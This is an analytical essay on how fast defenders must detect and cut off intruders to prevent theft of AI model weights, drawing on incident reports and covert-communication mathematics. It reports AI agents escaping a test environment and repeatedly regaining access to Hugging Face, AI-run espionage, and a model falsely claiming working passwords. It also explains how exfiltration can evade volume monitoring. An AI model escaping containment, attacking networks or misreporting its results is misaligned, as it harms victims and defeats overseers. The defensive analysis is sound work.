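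Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop. The alarm goes off a second after the robbers break the window, and they expect the police two minutes later. If the glass offers no protection, they have 121 seconds to take what they can. If it could resist a hammer for three minutes, the police would arrive before the robbers got through.

Safes have ratings for how many minutes they resist an attack with tools. Nobody can rate a firewall that way, so Schwartau argued in 2000 that defenders should concentrate on detecting and reacting to intrusions faster. He measured risk as the time an intruder has to do damage. That measure suits a theft of customer records, where the harm grows with every extra minute. But an incomplete copy of a model's weights is mostly useless, so a company that interrupts the copying at 90% has lost little, unless the thieves come back for the rest.

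A barrier helps only if the intruder meets it after setting off an alarm. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, adds up the delays from the first point of detection onward. The total should match the time the guards need to arrive. In Schwartau's terms, a fence that takes ten minutes to climb adds ten minutes to P, but if the first sensor is behind the fence, the fence also adds ten minutes to D. A company should therefore try to detect intruders at the edge of its network and put its slowest obstacles close to the valuable files.

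### An hour or a month

Suppose a company takes 20 hours to discover any intruder and another four to cut off their access. Two groups of thieves break in. Once inside, one needs an hour to finish stealing the data, and the other needs 30 days because it has to get past several internal barriers and send the data out slowly.

- One-hour theft: P = 1 hour, D + R = 24 hours. The thieves finish 23 hours before the company cuts them off.
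- 30-day theft: P = 720 hours, D + R = 24 hours. The company cuts the thieves off with 29 days to spare.

The intruder's dilemma hardly affects the first group. Even if the company detected them in the first second, its four-hour response would come three hours too late, so they don't need to be quiet. The slower thieves have to stay hidden until the last four hours of the month. A single detection before then is enough to stop them, provided the company succeeds in shutting them out.

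### How long discovery takes

Real companies usually take much longer than 20 hours. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median dwell time, the time from first access to discovery, at 14 days for attacks that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in the previous year's report. The 2025 median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

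In 52% of the investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself. An outside organisation told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time. A ransom demand ends the dwell time, so a short dwell time may mean only that the attacker had finished.

These figures cover organisations whose intrusions Mandiant investigated, which may not be typical. Like any dwell-time figure, they also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Nobody knows what share of intrusions that is, but if it were a third, the true median would be the time by which three quarters of the known intrusions had been discovered, which could be several times 14 days.

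For the same reason, the rise from 11 days to 14 is hard to interpret. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, thinks it likely reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. But spies made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, twice the previous share, and finding a long-hidden spy pushes the median up. Some of the longest dwell times may be underestimates. Intrusions with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so investigators may have to date the break-in from the oldest surviving trace.

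To apply the medians to the two groups of thieves, suppose discovery is equally likely at every moment and the company now needs only half an hour to cut them off.

| Median time to discovery | Chance of stopping the one-hour theft | Chance of stopping the 30-day theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29% | almost 100% |
| 1 day | 1.4% | almost 100% |
| 14 days | 0.1% | 77% |
| 122 days | 0.01% | 16% |

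A company that takes four months to notice spies will therefore usually be too late to stop even a theft that takes a month. The 16% may be too low for a theft of weights, since a spy who moves a very large file is probably easier to notice than one who reads a few emails a day.

### How fast intruders move

The other widely quoted figure is breakout time, which the security software vendor CrowdStrike (2026) defines as the time between initial access and lateral movement to another system. The average for criminal groups fell from about 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion exfiltration began within four minutes of initial access, according to CrowdStrike's February 2026 announcement. The water utility in CISA's tests isolated workstations within 20 minutes, which would have been fast enough for the average breakout but too slow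 for the fastest.

CrowdStrike's average breakout time covers the criminals it observed and leaves out spies. It also leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine, since they have no breakout time. Those who do reach one usually still have further to go to achieve their goal, so breakout time is better read as the time a defender has to deal with one infected computer before there are several.

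Some criminal groups specialise in getting a foothold, which they pass to another group. Mandiant reports an even steeper fall in the median time between first access and this hand-off, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the hand-off doesn't have to wait for a sale. The second group may still wait before using the tools, but a defender can no longer count on several quiet hours after an infection that looks minor.

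The 29 minutes and the 122 days are compatible because they measure different things. As Kutscher points out, criminals have been optimising for speed, while spies try to stay hidden. The intruder's dilemma is a much bigger problem for the spies.

### When AI runs the attack

In *Strategy, Not Speed*, Richard Bejtlich (2014) argued that officials worried too much about attacks at "network speed". He reasoned that data may travel that fast, but people run the intrusions, and people work at human speed. That premise was a good one at the time, but it is much weaker now that software can decide what to do next.

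In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators told the model they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the use of an exploit or the choice of data to take.

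Anthropic reports that the AI spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring what lay behind it, with 2 to 10 minutes of human effort. Extracting and sorting a database took it two to six hours, with 5 to 20 minutes of human effort. These times are not especially short, since the criminals who attacked MOVEit servers in 2023 needed about 15 minutes to get in and prepare to copy files. The AI made several requests a second at its peak, but the larger gain seems to have been in labour, because the same operators could attack many organisations at once.

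Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. When a single step takes hours, a ten-day response leaves time for many steps. Still, an AI supplier that watches for misuse can detect activity from outside the victim's network, including activity that the victim's own monitoring misses. An attacker can avoid this detection by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

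Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several break-ins in which criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group, used Claude. In one, they stole data in bulk from a software company within hours of first gaining access. In another, they went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

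Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded a faster attack on 10 May 2026. The attacker entered through an unpatched marimo notebook, a programming tool that runs in a web browser, and took cloud keys from it. The attacker used those keys to get a login key for another server, and from there copied an internal database. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, puts the whole attack at under an hour, but the published timestamps span 69 minutes. Sysdig recorded no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the attacker leaving the notebook and first using the stolen keys.

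Clark infers from the commands that an AI agent was composing them as it went. For example, it tried to copy a table that has never existed in the software it seemed to expect, and it left itself a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." Less than six minutes passed between the first use of the stolen keys and the last command against the database. A defender first alerted by the use of those keys would have had to notice and respond within that time, which few human teams could do reliably.

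AI's contribution to the speeds measured in 2025 is less clear. CrowdStrike links the fall in breakout time to AI, but its announcement doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Closer cooperation between criminals can explain the 22-second hand-off without AI being involved.

### AI on the defender's side

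In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent about two and a half days inside, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Whenever defenders closed one path, the agents regained access through another. R therefore has to include the time it takes to close the last path, which may be much longer than closing the first takes.

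Hugging Face also used AI to detect and investigate the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A language model sorting through security signals helped expose the intrusion, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruders had done and which passwords and keys they had touched. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had refused the task because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and advises other companies to have one ready before they need it.

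The response still came too late to stop the intruders from getting some internal datasets and several credentials. They had spread between Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a person within minutes on any day. In 2003, the analyst firm Gartner cited the need for round-the-clock monitoring as a reason not to buy intrusion detection. Schneier on Security's *The Speed of Security* (2003) replied that the need was real, and that "automatic software programs just don't cut it" without human intelligence. Software has become far better at sorting alerts since then, but companies that wait for a person to act still risk responding late on weekends.

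### The price of automatic isolation

Software can cut R to seconds by disconnecting a suspicious machine without asking anyone. That would also let defenders follow Mandiant's advice to treat minor malware alerts as high-priority warnings.

The trouble is false positives. Suppose the company described earlier, with about 1,000 of them a day, loses $100 of work for each laptop it wrongly isolates:

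1,000 × $100 × 365 = $36.5 million a year

If the company allows automatic isolation only for rules that produce ten false positives a day, the cost falls to $365,000, a small expense for protecting a model that cost tens of millions to train. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no good public measurements of how often automatic isolation stops legitimate work. But the example suggests starting with the most precise alerts, such as those from decoys.

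Isolating a server can cost far more than isolating a laptop. If one false positive a month disconnected the servers that run a company's model for its customers, and each outage cost $1 million, the company would lose $12 million a year. It may well prefer to have a person decide whether to isolate those servers. But they also hold the model's weights, so an intruder who has reached them is close to finishing, and waiting for a person to decide does the most harm there. An intruder could also set off false alarms on purpose until the company turns off the automatic response.

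Acting too early can also deprive defenders of information about the intruders. When intruders broke into some of Texas A&M University's 12,000 Unix computers in August 1992, the security team watched one compromised machine for a while before securing it. According to Bejtlich, the team learned that there were two levels of intruder, and that its first response, based on the less capable ones, wasn't enough to stop the others. If the team had disconnected the machine at once, it might have lost its only view of the more skilled group.

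Once they understood the scale of the problem, the staff assumed that every computer on campus was compromised. They blocked several important kinds of incoming connection for the whole university and restored them for each machine after cleaning it. This kept the intruders from using an overlooked machine as a base, but it also cut off legitimate users whose computers had not yet been cleaned.

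## Whether a detected intruder can try again

Even if the company catches the thieves in time, removes all their access, and loses no weights, it has ended only one campaign. The thieves still want the weights, and next month they can register another lookalike domain and write to another engineer. If a failed attempt sets them back very little, they can keep trying until one succeeds, so the company has to stop every attempt.

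### The chance over many campaigns

If m campaigns each succeed with chance s, all of them fail with probability (1 − s)^m, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s at 5% and 20 campaigns:

1 − 0.95^20 = 1 − 0.358 = 0.642

In the IRA's version of the defender's dilemma, an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. A company that defeats 95% of campaigns to steal its model weights still has a 64% chance of losing them within 20 tries, and it can't recall a copy once the thieves have it.

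| Chance that one campaign succeeds (s) | 5 campaigns | 20 campaigns | 50 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 22% | 71% | 99% | almost 100% |

The 22% in the last row comes from the earlier example that combined the two dilemmas. The 20 campaigns can come from one attacker or several, such as five groups that try four times each.

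The formula assumes that s stays the same however much the two sides learn. If the company learns enough from each failed campaign to cut s by a fifth, the chance of a theft within 20 campaigns is 22%, and it hardly rises with further campaigns. If the thieves learn instead and s grows by a tenth after each failure, the chance within 20 campaigns is 96%.

The formula also treats the campaigns as independent. Suppose 5% means that one company in 20 has an open path to its weights and the other 19 have none. Twenty campaigns against one of the 19 would all fail.

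### How often intruders come back

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) covers organisations that had hired Mandiant after a break-in and then paid FireEye, its parent company at the time, to monitor their networks. Of these organisations, 56% had faced at least one significant attack in the previous 19 months by the same group or one with similar motives. *M-Trends 2019* (2019) puts the figure at 64% and adds that state-sponsored groups frequently target a victim again if they lose access.

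A targeted phishing email can count as a significant attack, so the 64% measures how often attackers try again more than how often they succeed. Mandiant reports that 49% of customers with at least one significant attack were successfully attacked again within a year, but it doesn't say how far those intruders got. Organisations that pay for monitoring after a break-in may also have more reason than most to expect the intruders to return.

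Some evidence suggests that s can fall. Financial firms were among the three industries with the most significant attacks, yet they ranked only ninth of 16 for repeated successful ones. In Mandiant's experience, attacks on financial firms became less likely to succeed over time.

### What detection costs the intruder

Evicted intruders lose at least their foothold. The defenders may also record the intruders' programs and servers, report the exploited flaw to the software's maker, and warn other victims. Sometimes prosecutors or diplomats get involved.

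David Bianco, who later argued for the attacker's dilemma, ranked the technical losses in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). Mandiant had just published a report on APT1, a hacking group that it identified as a unit of the Chinese army. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for such groups.) Defenders were busy searching their networks for the domain names in the report. Bianco thought they were neglecting its more valuable details about how the group's tools behaved. The pyramid runs from what an intruder can replace most easily to what is hardest to replace:

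| What the defender can recognise and block | What the intruder must do about it |
|---|---|
| A file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) | Change a single bit of the file |
| An internet address | Use another one |
| A domain name | Register and host a new one, which can take a day or two |
| Traces that a tool leaves on a computer or in network traffic | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
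| The tool itself, in all its variations | Find or write another and learn to use it |
| A behaviour, such as reusing login data stolen from a computer's memory | Learn a new way of working |

Bianco reasons that an intruder who suddenly can't use many of their usual behaviours has to give up or start again from scratch. His ranking of what is hardest for intruders to change is convincing, but he doesn't measure the effort involved. AI has probably reduced some of that effort since 2013, because a model can write much of the code when a tool has to be rewritten. Behaviours are also hard to block when employees do the same things. In 2018, Mandiant still saw many known attackers succeed with the same methods as before, or very similar ones.

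The pyramid has no level for software flaws. Once the maker patches a secret flaw, an attacker can no longer use it against any organisation that installs the patch, not just the one that noticed the attack. A small criminal group may be unable to replace the flaw, while a large intelligence service may have others in reserve.

Dan Guido explains in an interview, Rapid7's *Dangerous Things #1* (2012), that his point about attackers' limited resources was the thesis of his earlier research on criminals who spread malicious software on a large scale. To work at that scale, such criminals depend on particular processes, which defenders can study and disrupt. *The Need for Analysis in Intelligence-Driven Defense* (2012) reports that MITRE's catalogue had tracked more than 8,000 flaws over a year, but Guido counted only 13 that attackers had exploited in 2010. A defender who blocks the few methods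 that attackers have invested in may therefore achieve more than one who patches every known flaw.

Guido told Aitel's mailing list in 2014 that the argument applied equally to APT groups, but his own forecasts suggest an important difference. Software makers had begun to run vulnerable programs in sandboxes, sealed-off areas that limit what a successful exploit can do. Guido told Rapid7 that mass-market criminals would lack the skill to break out and would rely more on tricking people, but he expected APT groups to develop the exploits they needed. An APT group with limited resources has to choose where to use them, but it may still be able to reach a target it cares about.

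### How an alert about a phone exposed SolarWinds

In 2020, someone with a FireEye employee's username and password tried to register a mobile device for the two-factor authentication the company required for remote logins. FireEye's systems automatically alerted the employee and the security team, and the employee told the team the device wasn't theirs. According to *FireEye Breach Discovery* (2021), a summary of press reports, the investigation established that there had been a breach before anyone knew how the intruders had got in.

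FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their computers. Intruders had hidden a backdoor in Orion updates that SolarWinds digitally signed between March and May 2020, and customers had installed the updates themselves. FireEye published the findings that December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*.

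The intruders' program waited up to two weeks before doing anything, then disguised its messages as Orion's own traffic. In many cases they used separate servers for each victim, so an address found in one network did not help defenders search the next. They also removed their backdoors once they could log in with real passwords. FireEye called this some of the best operational security it had ever observed.

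But all the victims of the tampered updates had the same backdoor, so one victim's discovery could expose the whole campaign. Once FireEye had found the backdoor, the company could publish ways to detect it and notify the other victims it knew of, in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

The backdoor looked up a web domain for instructions and shut down permanently if the answer was an address in certain ranges. By 15 December, several companies working together had made the domain return such an address. This disabled backdoors still waiting for instructions, but it didn't remove intruders who had already set up other access or recover months of stolen data.

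The US Justice Department spotted suspicious traffic before FireEye did, but didn't understand what it meant. This was in May 2020, before the department had signed a contract with SolarWinds, according to Techzine's *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020*, which relies on Wired's sources. If FireEye had only blocked the device and changed the employee's password, its detection might have done the intruders just as little harm.

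### Evictions that didn't last

MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* records that the US and British governments attributed the SolarWinds campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. The security company Volexity had already dealt with the same group at an American think tank. The group's first break-in went unnoticed for years. After it was removed, it came back through a flaw in the think tank's email server, and in July 2020 it broke in a third time through SolarWinds' software, according to Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank*. It mainly wanted the emails of particular people.

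Steven Adair's team had almost finished removing spies from a think tank's network when it noticed an odd pattern in the logs. The spies had got back in and gone straight to the email system. Reuters' *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months* (2020) calls such a return "a common enough occurrence" in this kind of work. A state can spread the effort of a campaign over many targets. The spies probably didn't tamper with SolarWinds' Orion software just to get back into one think tank, but once they had, trying again there took very little extra effort.

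Sometimes defenders evict one intruder and overlook another. In March 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, learned that a hacker had taken files from its servers. These were mainly network specifications and administrators' files, according to The Register (2016). OPM watched the hacker for about two months. When the hacker installed keystroke-recording software on the machines of people with access to sensitive servers, OPM evicted the hacker on 27 May in an operation it called the "Big Bang".

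A second intruder had logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor, according to a congressional report described by Krebs on Security (2016). The Big Bang didn't remove this intruder, who over the following months stole background investigations for security clearances, personnel files and fingerprints. OPM didn't detect the theft until April 2015, according to CBS News.

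OPM said the two intruders were unrelated, but the congressional committee thought they were probably connected, according to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected Congressional Probe Concludes*. If the committee was right, the files stolen by the first hacker may have made the second more likely to succeed. If OPM was right, evicting one group had no effect on the other group's plans. Either way, two months of watching one intruder didn't reveal the other.

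### Which states mind being caught

A state may also hold back because being caught would harm it in ways beyond the loss of the operation. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, gives a precise model of such an attacker. The paper is about parties who don't trust each other but want to compute something together from their private data, for example to run an electronic auction. Cryptographers had mostly assumed that a dishonest party would either follow the rules while trying to learn extra information, or be willing to break any rule. Aumann and Lindell add the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but weighs the benefit against the risk of being caught.

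A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. In the basic version of one such protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens one at random to check it. If the first party rigs one copy, the other catches it half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε is 9/10, and a party that rigs one copy still has a one in ten chance of escaping detection.

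Aumann and Lindell don't put a price on being caught, but it is easy to add one. Let G be what a state gains from a successful theft, and L what it loses if the victim catches it. Leaving aside the cost of the attempt, a theft is worth trying if:

s × G > ε × L

With s at 5% and ε at 90%, the state should hold back if L is more than 5.6% of G. A modest penalty can therefore deter an attacker who usually fails and usually gets caught. In the protocol, the honest parties learn who cheated, but a SOC may learn only that somebody broke in. If victims can identify the state behind only three in ten of the intrusions they detect, ε falls to 27%, and L must exceed 19% of G to deter the state.

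China's response to the APT1 report partly fits the model. APT1 took about 160 days to return to normal activity, and APT12, another exposed Chinese group, took about 150, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014). Both groups changed servers. According to slides by FireEye (2014), all the groups it followed reacted in a coordinated way. If groups whose tools were not in the report also paused, they were probably following orders, since they had nothing to replace.

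However, all of them eventually resumed normal activity against the same kinds of target. They had replaced the indicators at the lower levels of Bianco's pyramid but still used the same techniques, which are at the top. Mandiant concluded that China wanted both to obscure its data theft and to continue it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant*.

The model fits North Korea less well. Mandiant describes the country as "undeterred by international norms" in its use of hacking. Its bank thieves often spend a long time inside a network before they try to steal anything, and are willing to destroy the machines they have used. They have reason to hide before the theft, because a bank that noticed them could stop it. But a country already under heavy sanctions has less to lose from being accused afterwards. Defenders can still use the intruder's dilemma to defeat such a thief during a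 campaign, but the prospect of blame won't prevent the next campaign.

Deterrence may also have weakened over time. Kurt Baumgartner of the security company Kaspersky recalled that groups used to shut down their servers as soon as somebody reported on them, and sometimes stayed away for years. But the group Darkhotel carried on after its exposure, according to Security Affairs' *APT groups reappear from dark*. In July 2018 the United States indicted 12 Russian intelligence officers, and less than two years later Russia's foreign intelligence service had compromised SolarWinds' updates. However, nobody can count the operations that states called off for fear of being caught.

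### The value of delay and expense

Even an attacker who is sure to return needs time to prepare. In August 2023, an espionage group went quiet after Sophos, another security company, blocked its custom remote-control programs. The group, which Sophos calls Cluster Charlie, came back at the end of September with new techniques, according to Sophos' *Crimson Palace*. The pause lasted one to two months, compared with about five for APT1, whose exposure was public and much broader.

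Suppose a model's weights are worth stealing for two years, after which better models have replaced it, and s is 5%:

- One month between campaigns: 24 campaigns, and a 71% chance of theft.
- Five months between campaigns: about five campaigns, and a 23% chance of theft.

The delay helps even if the company learns nothing from the failed attempts, and it helps more if the company uses the time to lower s. It helps much less if the state has several teams that take turns.

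Detection can also make each attempt more expensive. An attacker needs 1/s campaigns on average to succeed, so the expected cost of a theft is the cost of one campaign divided by s. If a campaign costs $1 million, the upper limit for RAND's class of ten professionals, and s is 5%, a theft costs $20 million on average. That is cheap for a model that cost $78 million to train. If losing their tools raises the attackers' cost to $3 million per campaign, and the company's improvements halve s, the average rises to $120 million.

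A rival company might then prefer to train its own model, if it has the chips and engineers. The determined state service that Libicki and colleagues had in mind might still keep trying, but it would need 40 campaigns on average, which would take nearly 17 years at five months each. One such service in 40 would succeed on its first attempt.

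## Whether a larger theft is easier to notice

Thieves who want a complete model can't make the theft small, and Richard Bejtlich thought that size worked against intruders. In his 2009 post on the intruder's dilemma, he wrote that "the bigger the incident, the more likely someone is going to notice". In context, he meant the number of computers an intruder breaks into, and he didn't discuss how much data the intruder takes.

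### More machines or more data

The amount of data an intruder steals does not always match the number of machines they enter. The criminals who attacked MOVEit servers in 2023 copied large amounts of data from the first machine they entered. A spy who wants only a few emails a day may have to search dozens of machines to find the right mailbox.

For machines, Bejtlich's reasoning is the same as for stages. Suppose each machine that an intruder breaks into gives the defender a 2% chance of noticing:

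- 5 machines: 1 − 0.98^5 = 10%
- 50 machines: 1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

As with stages, the chances may not be independent, in which case 64% is too high. Still, the SolarWinds campaign supports the remark, since FireEye's discovery exposed the intruders at many other organisations. If they had attacked only one, less watchful victim, they might have gone undetected for much longer.

Data needs a different argument, because thieves can send the same terabyte in an hour or spread it over a year.

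### A model of speed and detection

Let V be the volume of data the thieves want and r the amount they send per day, so that the exfiltration takes V/r days. Let h be the chance per day that somebody detects it while it is under way. If the days are independent, the thieves finish unnoticed with probability:

(1 − h)^(V/r)

Whether thieves should hurry depends on how the daily risk of being noticed, h, changes with the amount they take each day, r. If h is the same at any speed, a slow theft is riskier because it lasts longer. If h is proportional to r, speed makes no difference to the total risk, because thieves who halve the daily amount halve the daily risk but double the number of days. If h is close to zero below a certain speed, thieves who stay below it can take as much as they like.

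When h is proportional to r, only the total volume counts. Suppose the risk is 0.2 per terabyte, so that sending 0.1 terabytes in a day carries about a 2% chance of detection. Statisticians call such a figure a hazard. The chance of escape is then exp(−0.2 × V), where exp is the exponential function and V is in terabytes:

- 3.6 terabytes: exp(−0.72) = 0.49
- 0.1 terabytes: exp(−0.02) = 0.98

With the invented figure of 0.2, a thief who takes a large model goes unnoticed about half the time, and one who takes a few hundred thousand documents nearly always does. A company would find it hard to measure its own figure.

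The next table shows the chance of escape for a 3.6-terabyte theft in all three cases. The constant h is 2% a day. In the last column, h is zero up to 0.2 terabytes a day and 50% above that.

| Amount sent per day | Days needed | h constant | h proportional to speed | h zero at low speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 TB | 3 | 94% | 49% | 13% |
| 0.12 TB | 30 | 55% | 49% | 100% |
| 0.012 TB | 300 | 0.2% | 49% | 100% |

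The best speed for the thieves in the first case is the worst in the third. Advice to watch for sudden large transfers, or for small persistent ones, is therefore incomplete unless it considers what the company can already detect.

### Which case a real network resembles

A constant h comes from risks that thieves face just by being in the network. Their remote-control program contacts its server every day, however little data they send. A technician may reinstall the machine they are using, analysts may run a routine search, or the police may find the thieves' server while investigating somebody else.

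For h to be proportional to r, every piece of data must have the same chance of attracting attention, regardless of when it leaves. This is roughly what happens if analysts check whether each transfer in a random sample of outgoing transfers has a business purpose.

The third case is probably the most common among companies that watch volume at all, because the simplest rule raises an alert when a machine sends more than a fixed amount in a day. The company has to set that amount high enough that backups and software releases don't cause too many false positives. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD test, the federal agency's tools didn't classify 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon as unusual.

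Most networks will have some mixture of the three, which can work much better than any one of them alone. Suppose the company in the table has both the 2% daily risk and the alert at 0.2 terabytes a day. Thieves who stay just within the limit need 18 days to take 3.6 terabytes, and they escape 70% of the time. If the company lowers the limit to 0.02 terabytes a day, they need 180 days and escape only 3% of the time. At that lower limit, a thief who wants just 0.1 terabytes needs five days and still escapes 90% of the time.

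In that company, Bejtlich's remark is true of data as well as machines. A larger theft is riskier because the alert forces the thieves to go slowly, and the daily risk makes going slowly dangerous. Neither measure has this effect alone. However, many legitimate transfers also exceed 20 gigabytes a day, and somebody has to deal with the extra alerts they trigger.

### The square-root law

A fixed daily limit is a crude way to monitor traffic because it ignores previous days. A more patient defender could add up the traffic over months and look for a small but persistent excess. Mathematicians have worked out how much anyone can hide from this kind of monitoring.

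The result first came from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a digital photograph. Andrew Ker of Oxford dates his conjecture to 2005 and his first proof of a version of it to 2006. In words, the amount that can safely be hidden grows only with the square root of the material that hides it. If T is the amount of ordinary traffic, then:

largest hidden amount = c × √T

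The constant c depends on the kind of traffic and on how much risk the sender will accept. With four times as much traffic, the sender can hide only twice as much, so the hidden share has to shrink as total traffic grows.

Suppose a hypothetical company sends out 10 terabytes on an average day, and the daily total typically varies by half a terabyte in either direction. If the days are independent, the total over 100 days typically varies by 0.5 × √100, or 5 terabytes, rather than 50, because high days and low days partly cancel out. Stolen data doesn't cancel out, so thieves who take 0.1 terabytes every day add 10 terabytes to the total over those 100 days.

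| Days | Typical variation in the total | Data stolen at 0.1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 TB | 0.1 TB |
| 25 | 2.5 TB | 2.5 TB |
| 100 | 5 TB | 10 TB |
| 400 | 10 TB | 40 TB |

Nobody could detect the theft on the first day. After 400 days, the excess is four times the typical variation, and a defender who has kept the totals would almost certainly notice it.

In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested the law with four methods of detecting hidden messages. They varied the size of both the message and the material around it, and the results closely matched the square root law.

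Researchers in radio communication found the same law for a sender who wants to hide that they are transmitting. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a watcher who can make two kinds of mistake, raising a false alarm or missing a real transmission. A watcher who decides by tossing a coin makes each mistake half the time, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The sender is well hidden if the watcher's sum stays close to 1, because watching is then barely better than guessing.

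Bash and colleagues prove that a sender who uses the channel T times can stay hidden in this sense while sending a number of bits on the order of √T. They also prove that if the number of bits grows faster than √T, over a long enough period either the watcher detects the transmission almost without error or the receiver can't read the message reliably. This holds no matter how long a secret key the sender and receiver share.

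Under this law, a theft of fixed size is harder to notice when it is spread over more time. Halving the daily amount cuts the statistical evidence per day to a quarter and doubles the number of days, so the total evidence falls by half. Bejtlich's remark therefore holds in a weaker form: among thefts that take the same time, the larger one is easier to notice, because the thief must take more each day.

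### When the watcher doesn't know what is normal

The proof by Bash and colleagues relies on the background noise having a constant strength that the watcher knows. The equivalent condition for a company is that its defenders know what normal traffic looks like, including how much it varies.

Suppose the defenders can't tell whether normal outbound traffic averages 10 or 10.2 terabytes a day. If the true average is 10, thieves who take 0.2 terabytes a day bring it to 10.2, which the defenders could mistake for normal traffic. Watching for more days doesn't help, because the uncertainty in the total grows as fast as the theft. The thieves could take 3.6 terabytes in 18 days, or 36 terabytes in 180, without being detectable from the totals.

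Later mathematical work reaches the same result. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) lists proofs that a sender can transmit hidden data at a steady rate when the watcher is unsure of the noise level or doesn't know the channel. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a survey, adds that the law may not hold for every kind of channel, even when the watcher knows both.

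The sender's knowledge matters too. A sender who could imitate normal traffic perfectly would leave no excess to detect, so the hidden amount could grow in proportion to the traffic. Filler, Ker and Fridrich mention this possibility in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, but they think anyone is unlikely to build such a system for material as complex as digital media, because neither side knows the source perfectly. The square root rule suits the many cases where the sender's imitation is flawed and the watcher knows enough to see the flaws. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, recommends it as a rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

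Few companies have steady traffic. It grows with the business, jumps when they launch a product, and differs between weekdays and weekends. A defender can make a theft easier to notice by watching something steadier than the company's total traffic. A server that sends the same kind of data to the same few places every day has a much narrower normal range than 10,000 laptops, so a theft of a given size stands out more.

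The law is also only an analogy for most network thefts. It assumes that the sender's data can be detected only through its statistics. Thieves who copy files to a rented server may also be noticed because the address, the account or the hour looks wrong, even if the volume doesn't. These clues reduce how much they can take unnoticed. Nobody can use the law to calculate a limit in terabytes, because the value of c for a real company is unknown.

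### Large thefts that nobody stopped

Four well-known data thefts lasted for months or went unnoticed for a year. They can't show how often a theft's size leads to its detection, since they are famous partly because nobody noticed them in time. They are more useful for showing what was missing when size didn't help defenders notice.

In spring 2016, a CIA employee took hacking tools and documents from the network where the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its software. The agency did not learn of the theft until March 2017, when WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had the collection, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and puts the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

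The upper figure is almost 190 times the lower one. With a hazard of 0.2 per terabyte, the thief would have had a 96% chance of escaping detection at the lower figure and a 0.1% chance at the upper. In reality, the difference hardly mattered, because nobody monitored what users did on the network and its servers kept no robust record of activity. Users also shared administrators' passwords, and the centre had no effective controls on removable drives. The network nonetheless met all the agency's requirements at the time. The task force admits that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of a publisher, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

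Size may also have protected some of the data by making it harder to copy. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools, partly because the folder's several terabytes "made it harder to export". It also noted that Gold was better protected, and that WikiLeaks was publishing older code when Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. This is an educated guess, since the network had few records. If it is right, the folder's size discouraged the thief even though nobody was watching.

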